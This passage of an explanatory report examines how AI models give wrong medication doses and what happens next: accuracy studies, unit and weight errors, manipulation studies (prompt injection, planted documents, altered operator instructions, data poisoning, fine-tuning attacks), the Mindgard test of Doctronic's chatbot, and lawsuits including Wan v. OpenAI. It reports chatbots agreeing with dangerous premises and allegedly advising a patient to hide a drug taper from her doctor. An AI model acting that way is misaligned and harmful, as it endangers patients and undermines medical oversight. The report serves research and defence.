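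Stopping a medicine at the wrong time is a dosing error too. People who take blood thinners must stop before some kinds of regional anaesthesia, because a needle near the spine can cause bleeding that damages the spinal cord. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compared the advice of ChatGPT and Gemini with American guidelines from 2025. The two look almost equal, with 64% and 62% of answers in line with the guidelines, but they went wrong in different ways:

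| Answer | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| In line with the guidelines | 64% | 62% |
| Stop too late before the procedure (dangerous) | 20% | 12% |
| Stop earlier than necessary | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time | 16% | 4% |

ChatGPT's wrong intervals were all too short, the only kind of error the study classes as dangerous. Stopping too early also carries a risk, because the patient spends longer without protection from clots. Advice on tapering a steroid or a sleeping pill over weeks would be harder to score, because several schedules may be reasonable and the right one depends on how the patient responds.

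### Tests with a product to sell

In October 2026, Doximity, an American company that runs a professional network for doctors, published a comparison between general AI models and its own dose checker, which it sells. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the checker did better and that the company described the general models as rife with errors. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) gives the checker's name as DoseCheck and describes clinical reliability as a major part of the company's pitch to hospitals.

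The result may still be right, since the other tests in this section make it believable that general models get some doses dangerously wrong. But a company that designs a test can choose questions that suit its product, even unintentionally, and is unlikely to publish a comparison that it loses. The ranking would be more persuasive if researchers with no stake in DoseCheck repeated the test with their own questions.

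A broader study, "First, do NOHARM", tested whether following an assistant's clinical advice would harm the patient. Doximity describes it as an independent project with more than 50 researchers, 29 physicians and 1,100 clinical scenarios in ten specialties. Doximity's assistant, Ask, outperformed OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

The NOHARM paper attributes 76.6% of errors to harms of omission, meaning that the assistant left out something the patient needed. This figure covers clinical decisions in general, not dosing specifically, but omissions matter in dosing too. An assistant might give the correct starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, but not mention the blood tests that show whether the dose is safe. This answer would pass a test that checks only the dose.

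### Why the answers go wrong

Many wrong answers start with a question that leaves out a necessary fact. The questions in the German study gave kidney function but not body weight, the reason for each medicine or whether the patient was on dialysis. A correct dose can depend on any of these, so a good pharmacist would have asked for them. Barbonus and colleagues left them out deliberately, to keep the questions uniform and to imitate a doctor typing in a hurry.

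Even when the weight is there, the assistant has to use the right one. Doctors often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault equation:

clearance (ml/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) ÷ (72 × creatinine (mg/dl)), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. When doctors use it to estimate kidney function, they replace some patients' actual weight with an "ideal" weight calculated from height. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), which tested small models, gives the example of a woman weighing 61.0 kg. When the formula and its variables were supplied, the program used an ideal weight of 52.8 kg. Without them, it used her actual weight. The estimate is proportional to weight, so using her actual weight made it about 16% higher. For a patient near a cut-off, that could lead to a full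 dose instead of a reduced one.

An assistant can do a complex calculation correctly and still make a mistake converting units. One of the patients in Hambrick and colleagues' study was a 10 kg toddler on dialysis who needed the antibiotic meropenem. Claude correctly calculated how fast the dialysis machine would clear the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day and described this as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7, so the hourly figure was ten times too high. The daily dose was too low, since the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg for a child of that weight. A nurse who followed the hourly figure instead would have given several times too much.

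Assistants can give outdated doses because a model is trained on text written before a certain date. The version of GPT-4o listed in the German study had a training cut-off of October 2023, a year before the researchers questioned it. Unless the assistant looks up the current label, it has no information about later changes. A search may not help if it finds an old page. For example, a page from before the United States moved to a single strength of children's paracetamol might list 1.5 ml of the old 100 mg/ml drops for a child who needs 150 mg. The same volume of the newer 32 mg/ml syrup contains only 48 mg, about a third of the intended dose.

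Guessing instead of asking may be the most important of these problems at home, because people who don't know which details matter will leave some out. Mistral-7B recognised only three of Kousar and colleagues' 42 ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6-terra recognised 33, so newer models are much better at this, but the obvious remedies can cause other errors. When the researchers told the models to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, false approvals fell, but accuracy sometimes fell too. When they supplied the official drug facts, accuracy rose, but models could become more likely to overlook missing information. Perhaps having the facts makes a question look answerable when it isn't.

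Assistants also differ in how often they acknowledge uncertainty. In the antibiotic study, Claude did so in all 18 of its answers and ChatGPT in none.

Finally, an assistant may accept a mistake in the question. Suppose a woman with arthritis writes, "My doctor told me to take methotrexate every day. Is morning or evening better?" Taking this weekly medicine daily can be fatal, so an assistant that simply recommends the evening has failed to correct a dangerous mistake. Training is probably part of the cause, because developers tune models towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with.

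The paracetamol and ibuprofen questions do not clearly show how often a model approves a dose because the user proposed it, since it may also approve a dose because it misapplied the rule. Some of the results seem to reflect a tendency to say yes. Mistral-7B approved 89% of the permitted doses and 61% of the prohibited ones. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking about the same dose twice, once neutrally and once as a user who is already convinced it is safe.

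Answers also vary by chance, because most assistants choose their words partly at random. Barbonus and colleagues found no significant change in overall scores after eight days, which seems to conflict with the elevenfold differences in the antibiotic study. The antibiotic study's cases were much harder, but an overall score can also hide changes in the dose. For patients on 10 to 14 medicines, Gemini's score for correct doses in English changed by 16.9% between the two dates, although its overall score didn't change significantly.

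### When people use the answers

All of these tests score what the assistant writes, but a patient's dose depends on what a person does next. In a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which newer models have since replaced, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

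The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The people often left out details the model needed, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from its answer. The trial was about symptoms, not doses, so the gap may be a different size for dosing questions. But a parent asking about a syrup can make the same mistakes, by not mentioning the strength or by picking the wrong number from a long reply.

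Better questions from newer models might narrow the gap. Testing this would take another trial with real people, because in this one a model's score on its own did not reliably predict how well people did when using it.

Professionals seem to benefit more from an assistant. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Citations made the physicians trust the model's advice more, whether or not it was correct. With a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%.

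This complicates the good results for OpenEvidence, which cited real and relevant sources in every answer in the antibiotic study. Doctors can use citations to check a dose, but a doctor in a hurry may trust the dose because it has a citation, without reading the source. A tool that gives fewer wrong answers could therefore still cause about as many wrong doses as a less accurate one, if its users catch fewer of the errors.

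### From wrong answers to wrong doses

A test error rate measures how often an assistant gives wrong answers, not how often people take wrong doses. In an invented example, 1,000 parents ask a chatbot for a dose, and it gets 5% of the answers wrong. If 60% of the parents with a wrong answer follow it, 30 children get a wrong dose. If 4% of the 950 parents with a correct answer misread it or measure the dose badly, another 38 children get a wrong dose. The total can depend as much on the parents as on the chatbot, and at the same 4% rate, 40 children would get a wrong dose even if every answer were correct.

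Researchers choose questions that will reveal differences between models, so their tests probably contain more difficult cases than everyday use does. Half of Kousar and colleagues' questions were about prohibited doses. If only one in 20 real questions is about such doses, a model that approves 15% of them would do so in fewer than 1% of conversations. Across millions of conversations, that could still affect many people. Nobody outside the companies can see what share of real questions concerns prohibited doses, or how many users mention their weight, their kidneys or the strength on the bottle.

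Whether a chatbot reduces dosing errors also depends on what people would have done without it, which the test score does not measure. A chatbot that leads to wrong doses for 68 of the 1,000 children is an improvement if their parents would otherwise have guessed and given 80 of them a wrong dose, but it is much worse than no chatbot if the parents would have phoned a pharmacist and only 20 children would have received a wrong dose.

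A trial could measure dosing errors directly. Researchers would give parents a bottle of syrup, a syringe and a child's weight, and let some use a chatbot and others use the label or a pharmacist's advice. They would then measure the volume in each syringe.

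## Tests of assistants that have been manipulated

Some researchers test assistants by trying to make them give dangerous advice. The success rates of these attacks do not account for how often people attempt them in practice, so they are not comparable with error rates for ordinary questions. Most of these tests also involve wrong medicines or false health claims, and few include doses.

The number of people an attack could harm depends largely on where it enters. The table gives an invented example of a dosing error for each of the four main routes. The operator is the company or person who sets up an assistant and writes the instructions it follows in every conversation.

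| Where the manipulation enters | Who could be harmed | A possible dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Usually one user | The assistant approves three times the usual dose of a painkiller |
| A document or web page the assistant reads | Everyone whose question leads the assistant to that text | Many parents get the same doubled dose for a child |
| The operator's instructions | Everyone who uses that service | A clinic's chatbot tells patients to stop a steroid at once instead of tapering it |
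| The training data | Users of every product built on that model | Several apps give the same wrong starting dose of insulin |

### The user's messages

A user may manipulate an assistant, for example to get approval for more of an opioid. But malicious software can alter a message before it reaches the assistant, and then the user is the victim. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of tampering in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, running 12 invented cases on three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%), compared with four of 108 without manipulation.

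The recommendations counted as unsafe varied widely in severity. In 45 of the manipulated conversations, the attack tried to make the model recommend red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for conditions such as diabetes, and it succeeded in all 45. In the most alarming case, the attack promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it in all six attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times.

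The researchers then tried the thalidomide case on larger models, five times each. When manipulated, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times. None did without manipulation. Newer models have since replaced these, and 15 conversations about one drug can give only a rough estimate of how often the manipulation works. The study didn't test doses, but a model that recommends thalidomide in pregnancy probably has no reliable protection against recommending a wrong dose.

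The small models' bad advice often persisted after a follow-up question about safety, in 75 of the 108 manipulated conversations (69.4%). The rate was 38.9% for Claude 3 Haiku, so Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026) is wrong to put it above 80% for all three models. Even so, patients can't reliably check a dose by asking the same chatbot whether it is safe.

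*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, on a larger set of tasks that included dosing. Depending on the model, 64% to 99% of answers could have caused serious harm when the manipulation was in the user's message, and 2% to 64% when it was in a document. The four models that did worst with documents had all received extra training on medical text, so such training doesn't guarantee safety.

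These percentages may be too high. Another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful whenever the grade came back in an unusable form, which happened in about 27% of cases. Each percentage is also based on fewer than 70 cases, and all 13 models are now old.

### Doctronic's chatbot and the doctor's note

In January 2026, Mindgard, a London company that sells security tests for AI systems, manipulated the public chatbot of Doctronic, an American telehealth company. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the testers got it to state that the standard dose of OxyContin is 30 mg every 12 hours, triple the typical dose for most adults. OxyContin is a slow-release opioid, and too much of it can stop a person's breathing. Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic in January and disclosed it publicly in March, saying the flaws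 remained.

The test attracted attention because Doctronic also supplies the AI for Utah's prescription renewal programme. Doctronic and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that Mindgard had not tested the renewal system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said this system reads the patient's medicines from their records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed and checks doses against outside databases. He said the chatbot's text "doesn't authorize a prescription". Mindgard's founder answered that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

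The reply is convincing for OxyContin in Utah if the system works as Pavelle describes. The programme excludes controlled substances, and a chatbot's false statement doesn't change a rule in ordinary software. Pavelle also pointed out that the manipulation lasted one session and did not affect other users.

The reply is weaker where a clinician reads what the chatbot has written. Mole (2026) reports in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* that Doctronic's patients across the country must use the chatbot before they can see one of its doctors. Axios warned that a malicious user could alter the medical summary from a session. Pavelle answered that a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it, and that Doctronic excludes controlled substances "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". For every other medicine, the main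 safeguard is therefore the doctor, who may be relying on the note.

Suppose a woman takes 50 micrograms of levothyroxine a day for an underactive thyroid, but the note lists her dose as 150 micrograms. Many adults take 150, so the number would not look odd. A doctor who opens her pharmacy record will see the discrepancy, but one who works from the note could triple her dose. An OxyContin error might be easier to spot because doctors tend to double-check opioids.

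It isn't clear how often doctors would catch this. In Utah's pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. High agreement could mean that the recommendations were good or that the doctors read them quickly. The earlier finding that physicians often accept incorrect advice with a citation is a reason to worry that they read too quickly. Doctronic could test this by adding false notes about fictional patients to the review queue and counting how many its doctors catch.

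Pavelle also doubted that patients would try to get improper doses of the medicines Utah allows, since he knew of no large black market for statins. That is a fair point about patients who manipulate the chatbot themselves, but it doesn't cover someone who tampers with another person's session. A patient who already has tablets at home could also take three times the correct dose without a new prescription.

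### Documents, web pages and clinical notes

Many assistants search the web or read files before they answer, and an attacker can plant text there without contacting the user. *MPIB* found this less effective than tampering with the user's message, but one web page can reach far more people. The researchers gave the model the planted document directly, whereas a real attacker would also need the assistant to find it. Even so, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, says that planted text is often a more pressing risk than corrupted training data for tools that retrieve documents or act for users.

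In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added a single false passage to the patient's record in 591 exam-style cases. Depending on the system, the passage changed between 22% and 61% of previously correct answers to a wrong answer the researchers had picked. Some of the systems were teams of AI agents that discuss a case before deciding, but this didn't reliably help. With one model, the attack worked in 52% of cases against the model alone and in 61% against a team.

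The best existing defence reduced these rates to between 10% and 24%. The paper's own defence reduced them to between 4% and 7%. It separates the patient's symptoms and test results from the opinions in the record, then checks each opinion against those findings alone. When given this check as a separate task, the same models rejected the false passage in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had just followed it.

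This defence may work less well for doses. A child's symptoms and test results can show that she needs an antibiotic, but not how many milligrams per kilogram. Checking the dose depends on what the model learned in training, or on a separate dosing reference that the attacker has not tampered with.

A false line in a clinical note can also be an honest mistake, because clinicians copy old notes and mistype numbers. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that added one invented recommendation to real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients go home. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this. The overall failure rate for such notes was 47%, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). Discharge notes misled the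 models more often than social media posts did, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

A wrong dose in one patient's discharge note would normally harm only that patient, but an error in a shared template for these notes could reach everyone on the same medicine. An assistant that summarises the notes would then repeat the wrong dose in different words, so its summary might look like a second opinion.

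### The operator's instructions

Users rarely see an operator's standing instructions, so they are unlikely to notice if someone changes them. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) instructed five well-known models to give false answers to health questions in a convincing scientific tone. Some models partly resisted, which one of the researchers took as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible (University of South Australia, 2025).

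RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports that the study also examined public custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, which gave false health information 97% of the time. That figure covers only chatbots that produce disinformation, and the questions were about health claims in general. For doses, the more likely danger may be a legitimate service whose instructions an intruder or a careless employee has altered. If a clinic's instructions list ten units of insulin where they should list one, every patient who asks could get the same tenfold overdose.

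### The training data

Corrupted training data could affect the most people, because many products can share one model. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a large training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. The effect was modest, with harmful answers increasing by 4.8% according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

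Corrupting the training that adapts a finished model to a particular job had a much larger effect. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o on normal answers about hospital patients and another on harmful ones. The version trained on harmful answers recommended a dangerous drug combination in 60.2% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the other. The attack needed a substantial share of bad examples, so it would be hard to carry out without access to the company's own data.

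The corrupted model scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and the clean version scored 80.8%. On another benchmark, the corrupted model was 6.5 points behind, but the clean versions that the researchers trained for different tasks differed from each other by almost as much. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark results would have had no reason to suspect a problem with one group of drugs.

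### Scattered mistakes and shared sources

Ordinary mistakes tend to be spread across many medicines, with some doses too high and others too low. A corrupted shared source instead gives many people the same wrong dose of the same medicine, perhaps on the same day. Counting all wrong answers together can hide this difference.

Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 dosing questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Someone then plants a false dosing table for a medicine that people ask about 200 times a day, and the table corrupts 60% of those answers. Wrong answers about that medicine rise from about four a day to 120, but the overall error rate only rises from 2% to 2.1%. The company would probably miss the attack if it tracked only the overall rate, but it could spot the attack within a day by tracking each medicine separately.

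One unusual infection after an injection may look like bad luck, but several from the same batch of medicine suggest contamination at the factory. Investigators can use the batch number on the package to connect patients who have never met, and the manufacturer can use it to identify what to recall. An assistant's answer has no batch number, and the closest equivalents, the model version and the list of sources, are useful only if someone saved them. An attacker can also delete a false web page before anyone looks.

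The drug library of an infusion pump is an even closer comparison. It is a file of medicines, concentrations and dose limits that a hospital loads onto many pumps. If the library lists a drug at 1 mg/ml but the pharmacy supplies bags of 10 mg/ml, a nurse who correctly enters 2 mg an hour will get a flow of 2 ml an hour, and the patient will receive 20 mg an hour. Every patient on that drug will get ten times the intended dose. Retraining the nurses would not prevent this, but correcting the library entry would fix every pump that receives the update.

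An AI company could also correct a shared source for all its users at once, probably faster than a manufacturer could recall a medicine. But patients who have already written the wrong dose on the box will keep taking that dose. The company would have to search old conversations to find and warn them, and it may not have kept those conversations or know who the users were.

A second check is also weaker when both checkers rely on the same source. In Sakib and colleagues' experiments with one team of agents, most members agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds of cases under attack. The attacked agents had all read the same false passage, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right. The same problem arises when a doctor and a pharmacist rely on the same assistant.

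A cluster of identical wrong doses can result from manipulation, but also from an outdated web page or a faulty model update. In each case, the first step for investigators is to find what the answers have in common and correct it. An attack on one user's session produces no such cluster and will look like any other isolated mistake.

### Whether manipulation has harmed anyone

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a manipulated assistant harming a patient, through a wrong dose or otherwise. All the attack studies used simulated conversations, invented cases or existing records, so no patient acted on the answers. The summary in OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), an AI incident monitor's entry on the Asan study, describes a risk and identifies no injured patient. Neither Axios nor MedCity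 News reports that Doctronic's chatbot harmed anyone.

This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The victim would see an ordinary, confident answer, and a hospital treating the overdose would probably record a dosing error without asking which web page the assistant had read.

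## Case reports and lawsuits

Doctors and families have described several people who came to harm after asking an ordinary chatbot for advice, with no suggestion that anyone had manipulated it. Their accounts appear in a medical journal, in newspapers and in lawsuits. For any of them to show that an assistant caused harm through a dose, four things must be true:

1. The assistant gave the advice. The conversation itself is the best evidence of this.
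2. The person acted on the advice. A blood test or a count of the remaining tablets can help to confirm it.
3. The person would not have done the same thing anyway. A man who had already decided to double his painkillers might have ignored any answer he didn't like.
4. The dose caused the harm, and not the illness, another medicine or chance.

### Causality scales and the bromide case

Doctors and regulators have standard methods for judging whether a medicine caused a reaction. The Naranjo scale, from 1981, has ten questions, such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when they stopped, and whether something else could explain it. Each answer can add or subtract points. A total of 9 or more means the drug is rated a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

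The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, relies on judgement instead of points. An assessor rates the link between the drug and the event as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, mainly by considering how well the timing fits and whether an illness or another drug could explain the event. Two other categories cover cases with too little information.

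*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet, so for three months he had used sodium bromide instead, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. Too much bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital. This was a substitution rather than a dosing error, but the medical evidence is unusually good.

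The Naranjo scale works well here. The reaction is well known (1 point), it followed the bromide (2), it improved after he stopped (1), his blood level was toxic (1) and there was objective evidence of the illness (1), for a total of 6 points. Because he also had several vitamin deficiencies, the question about other causes could add 2 points or subtract 1. The final score is therefore between 5 and 8, which makes bromide a probable cause. But the score would be the same if he had got the idea from a friend, since both scales cover only the fourth link in the chain and don't measure what ChatGPT contributed.

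ChatGPT's part is much less certain. The doctors had no record of the man's conversation and accepted that they would never know exactly what it told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man may have received a similar answer. Eichenberger and colleagues thought that whatever he read about swapping chloride for bromide was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

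Later retellings are more definite. The Times of India's *Doctors warn against relying on AI tools for medical advice* (2025) describes a ChatGPT diet plan that advised the man to replace all his table salt with bromide, though his own doctors did not know whether ChatGPT had told him to do so. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

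### Wan v. OpenAI

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop her epilepsy medicine, lamotrigine, and that this contributed to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. No court has ruled on the claims.

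Wan had severe epilepsy and had been on medical leave from Amazon since 2021. Lamotrigine had cut her seizures to a few a month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. In November 2025, Amazon told her it would lay her off, and her permission to work in the United States was due to expire in mid-February. She worried that the drug affected her speech and would count against her in job interviews. In January 2026, she asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about reducing her dose.

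According to the complaint, the plan began on 16 January and lowered her daily dose from 400 mg to zero over about 25 days. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) adds that ChatGPT allegedly sped up the reductions later. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper at a doctor's appointment on 29 January and praised her for declining a blood test to measure her lamotrigine level.

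As her dose fell, Wan described trouble reading and gaps in her memory. Once she found herself in bed and remembered nothing since sitting on the sofa with her computer. The New York Times obtained her conversations. *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), an account of the newspaper's findings by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that ChatGPT explained a lapse of this kind as a "low-power mode" before sleep. When she asked whether she should restart the medicine and reduce it more slowly, ChatGPT told her to stay at zero. She died on or about 12 February.

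OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its spokesman said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and asking for missing information.

The evidence that ChatGPT gave the advice looks strong, because the newspaper had the complete logs of more than 270,000 messages over three years. There is also good evidence that Wan followed the advice. A test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, compared with a laboratory range of 3 to 14.

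It is harder to know whether she would have stopped anyway. She raised the idea herself, had a pressing reason and distrusted her doctors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that she had earlier asked whether she could cut up her antidepressant tablets without telling the doctor, and ChatGPT replied that she "can absolutely do that". But the New York Times counted at least 158 times she voiced concern about the taper. Someone who voices concern that often has probably not made up her mind, and firm advice to call her doctor and restart the medicine might well have persuaded her.

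The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Harrison Dupré's article attributes her death to a seizure, but the diagnosis doesn't require evidence of one. It means that a person with epilepsy died suddenly and the examiner found no other cause. Stopping an effective drug makes seizures more likely, and frequent convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor for SUDEP. But people who take their medicine also die of SUDEP. An assessor using the WHO-UMC system would probably rate the link between stopping the drug and her death as "possible" at most, because her epilepsy alone could explain the death. The Naranjo scale fits poorly because most of its questions concern the effects of taking a drug, not of stopping one.

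Coincidence seems unlikely, though. Even if her risk of SUDEP on full treatment were 1% a year, an invented and high figure, the chance of it happening in any particular four weeks would be less than 0.1%.

If the allegations are right, ChatGPT's error was to plan a taper for Wan at all, and it could have avoided this only by taking account of what she had told it about her illness. Her doctor, who helps to run an epilepsy centre in Seattle, said that with her history he would never have considered tapering a drug that was clearly working. The alleged plan took about 25 days, and the American label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, by about half each week. A researcher who checked only the schedule against the label might have marked it as correct, although the label's advice is for patients who have a reason to stop.

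### Two more disputed cases

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025. He had taken kratom (a plant product with opioid-like effects), alcohol and the sedative Xanax. Hours before he died, he asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would relieve the nausea he felt after taking kratom. ChatGPT replied that the combination was dangerous and then suggested a dose. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son* (2026). In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version involved is no longer available, as it later said about Wan.

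Toxicology confirmed that Nelson took Xanax, but not that he did so because of the reply. He had discussed drugs with ChatGPT for 18 months and might have taken Xanax anyway. Alcohol, kratom and Xanax can all slow breathing, so it is also hard to tell how much the Xanax contributed. Since he was not taking the drugs as treatment, a regulator might code the case as misuse or abuse instead of a medication error.

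A 30-year-old woman in Hyderabad lost a transplanted kidney after she stopped taking prescribed medicine. Her doctor told the Times of India that ChatGPT had advised her she no longer needed the drugs because her creatinine was normal. This reasoning is wrong, since creatinine stays normal after a transplant partly because the patient takes drugs that stop the immune system from attacking the new kidney.

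If she stopped those drugs, that is a very plausible reason for the loss. But the article describes her as stopping antibiotics in one sentence and "all her medication" in the next, and stopping antibiotics alone would be a much less convincing cause. Nobody has published the conversation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists the case under *Alleged Harmful Health Outcomes Following Reported Use of Purported ChatGPT-Generated Medical Advice*, a title that marks the harm, the use of the advice and its source as unconfirmed. Some transplant patients also stop taking their tablets without consulting a chatbot.

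| | Wan | Nelson | Hyderabad patient | Bromide patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant give the advice? | Yes, according to the logs | Yes, according to the logs | Only the patient's account | Only the patient's account |
| Did the person act on it? | Probably, given the low drug level | Xanax was in his body | Her doctor says so | He certainly took bromide |
| Would they have done it anyway? | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | He would have avoided chloride, but perhaps not with bromide |
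| Did it cause the harm? | Plausible, but epilepsy could explain the death | Plausible, with alcohol and kratom | Very plausible if she stopped anti-rejection drugs | Almost certainly |

The third question is unresolved in every case, and medicine has no standard scale for it. Messages sent before the advice may help answer it, because they can show whether the user was asking for permission or still deciding. It would also help to know how the user treated the chatbot's other suggestions. If Wan had often ignored its advice, the case that she stopped lamotrigine because of it would be weaker.

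### Stopping a medicine, over weeks of conversation

Wan and the transplant patient allegedly came to harm by taking too little medication. About as many of the individual cases involve taking too much, or taking an unsuitable drug. The Logical Indian's *AIIMS Doctor Warns Against ChatGPT Self-Diagnosis After Patient Suffers Internal Bleeding* describes a patient who bled after treating back pain with anti-inflammatory painkillers that an AI tool had suggested. These drugs can cause bleeding even at ordinary doses, so the patient's dose may have been within the limit.

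Kousar and colleagues counted approvals of prohibited doses for two painkillers. That method can't detect advice to take too little. With epilepsy or transplant medicines, the danger is a model that discourages people from taking their tablets.

The conversations also lasted much longer than those in the tests. Most researchers ask a question once, or repeat it in a fresh conversation. Wan exchanged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025. When she first asked about reducing lamotrigine, it suggested consulting a doctor, but over several hours it shifted to praising her for managing her own dose. Nelson's parents describe a similar change over a longer period. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports their claim that earlier versions sometimes refused to answer his questions about drugs, while GPT-4o gave more direct guidance and used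 his history to shape its replies.

The more questions a patient asks a model, the more likely she is to get at least one bad answer. If the model wrongly reassures a worried patient 2% of the time and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one false reassurance in 158 questions is 96%. In a real conversation the answers aren't independent, because the model also reads its own earlier replies. After telling a patient several times that her symptoms are signs of recovery, it may be more likely to say so again.

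OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that a study of ChatGPT's advice on when to seek care did not represent how people use it. The complaint is reasonable, but more realistic tests could also find more errors. Researchers could give a current model the first 500 messages of a conversation like Wan's and ask it whether to restart the medicine, then ask the same question in a new conversation and compare the answers.

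### What chat logs can prove

Some of these cases include chat logs, which are much better evidence than a patient's memory of something they read online. The logs preserve the exact words in order. They can also show what the assistant had been told before it answered, so readers can judge whether the answer was reasonable.

Chat logs don't show what the person did away from the screen, or what they had heard from friends. Each side in a lawsuit will also quote the passages that help it, and few people will read 270,000 messages to check. In the Nelson case, a lawyer quoted by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family, said that ChatGPT gave no warning that the mix could be fatal, although ChatGPT had described it as dangerous. Both statements may be accurate, but a reader who sees only one will get the wrong idea of the conversation.

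Wan wrote in Chinese, so the English quotations are translations. Her parents allege that writing in Chinese made ChatGPT less likely to refuse. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in Chinese and English.

Courts can force companies to hand over logs. According to Edelson (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies, a judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to produce 20 million anonymised conversations in a copyright case. Such a sample could in principle show how many people ask about doses and what they leave out, but not who was harmed, because nobody could match anonymous conversations to hospital records.

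### Why cases cannot give a rate

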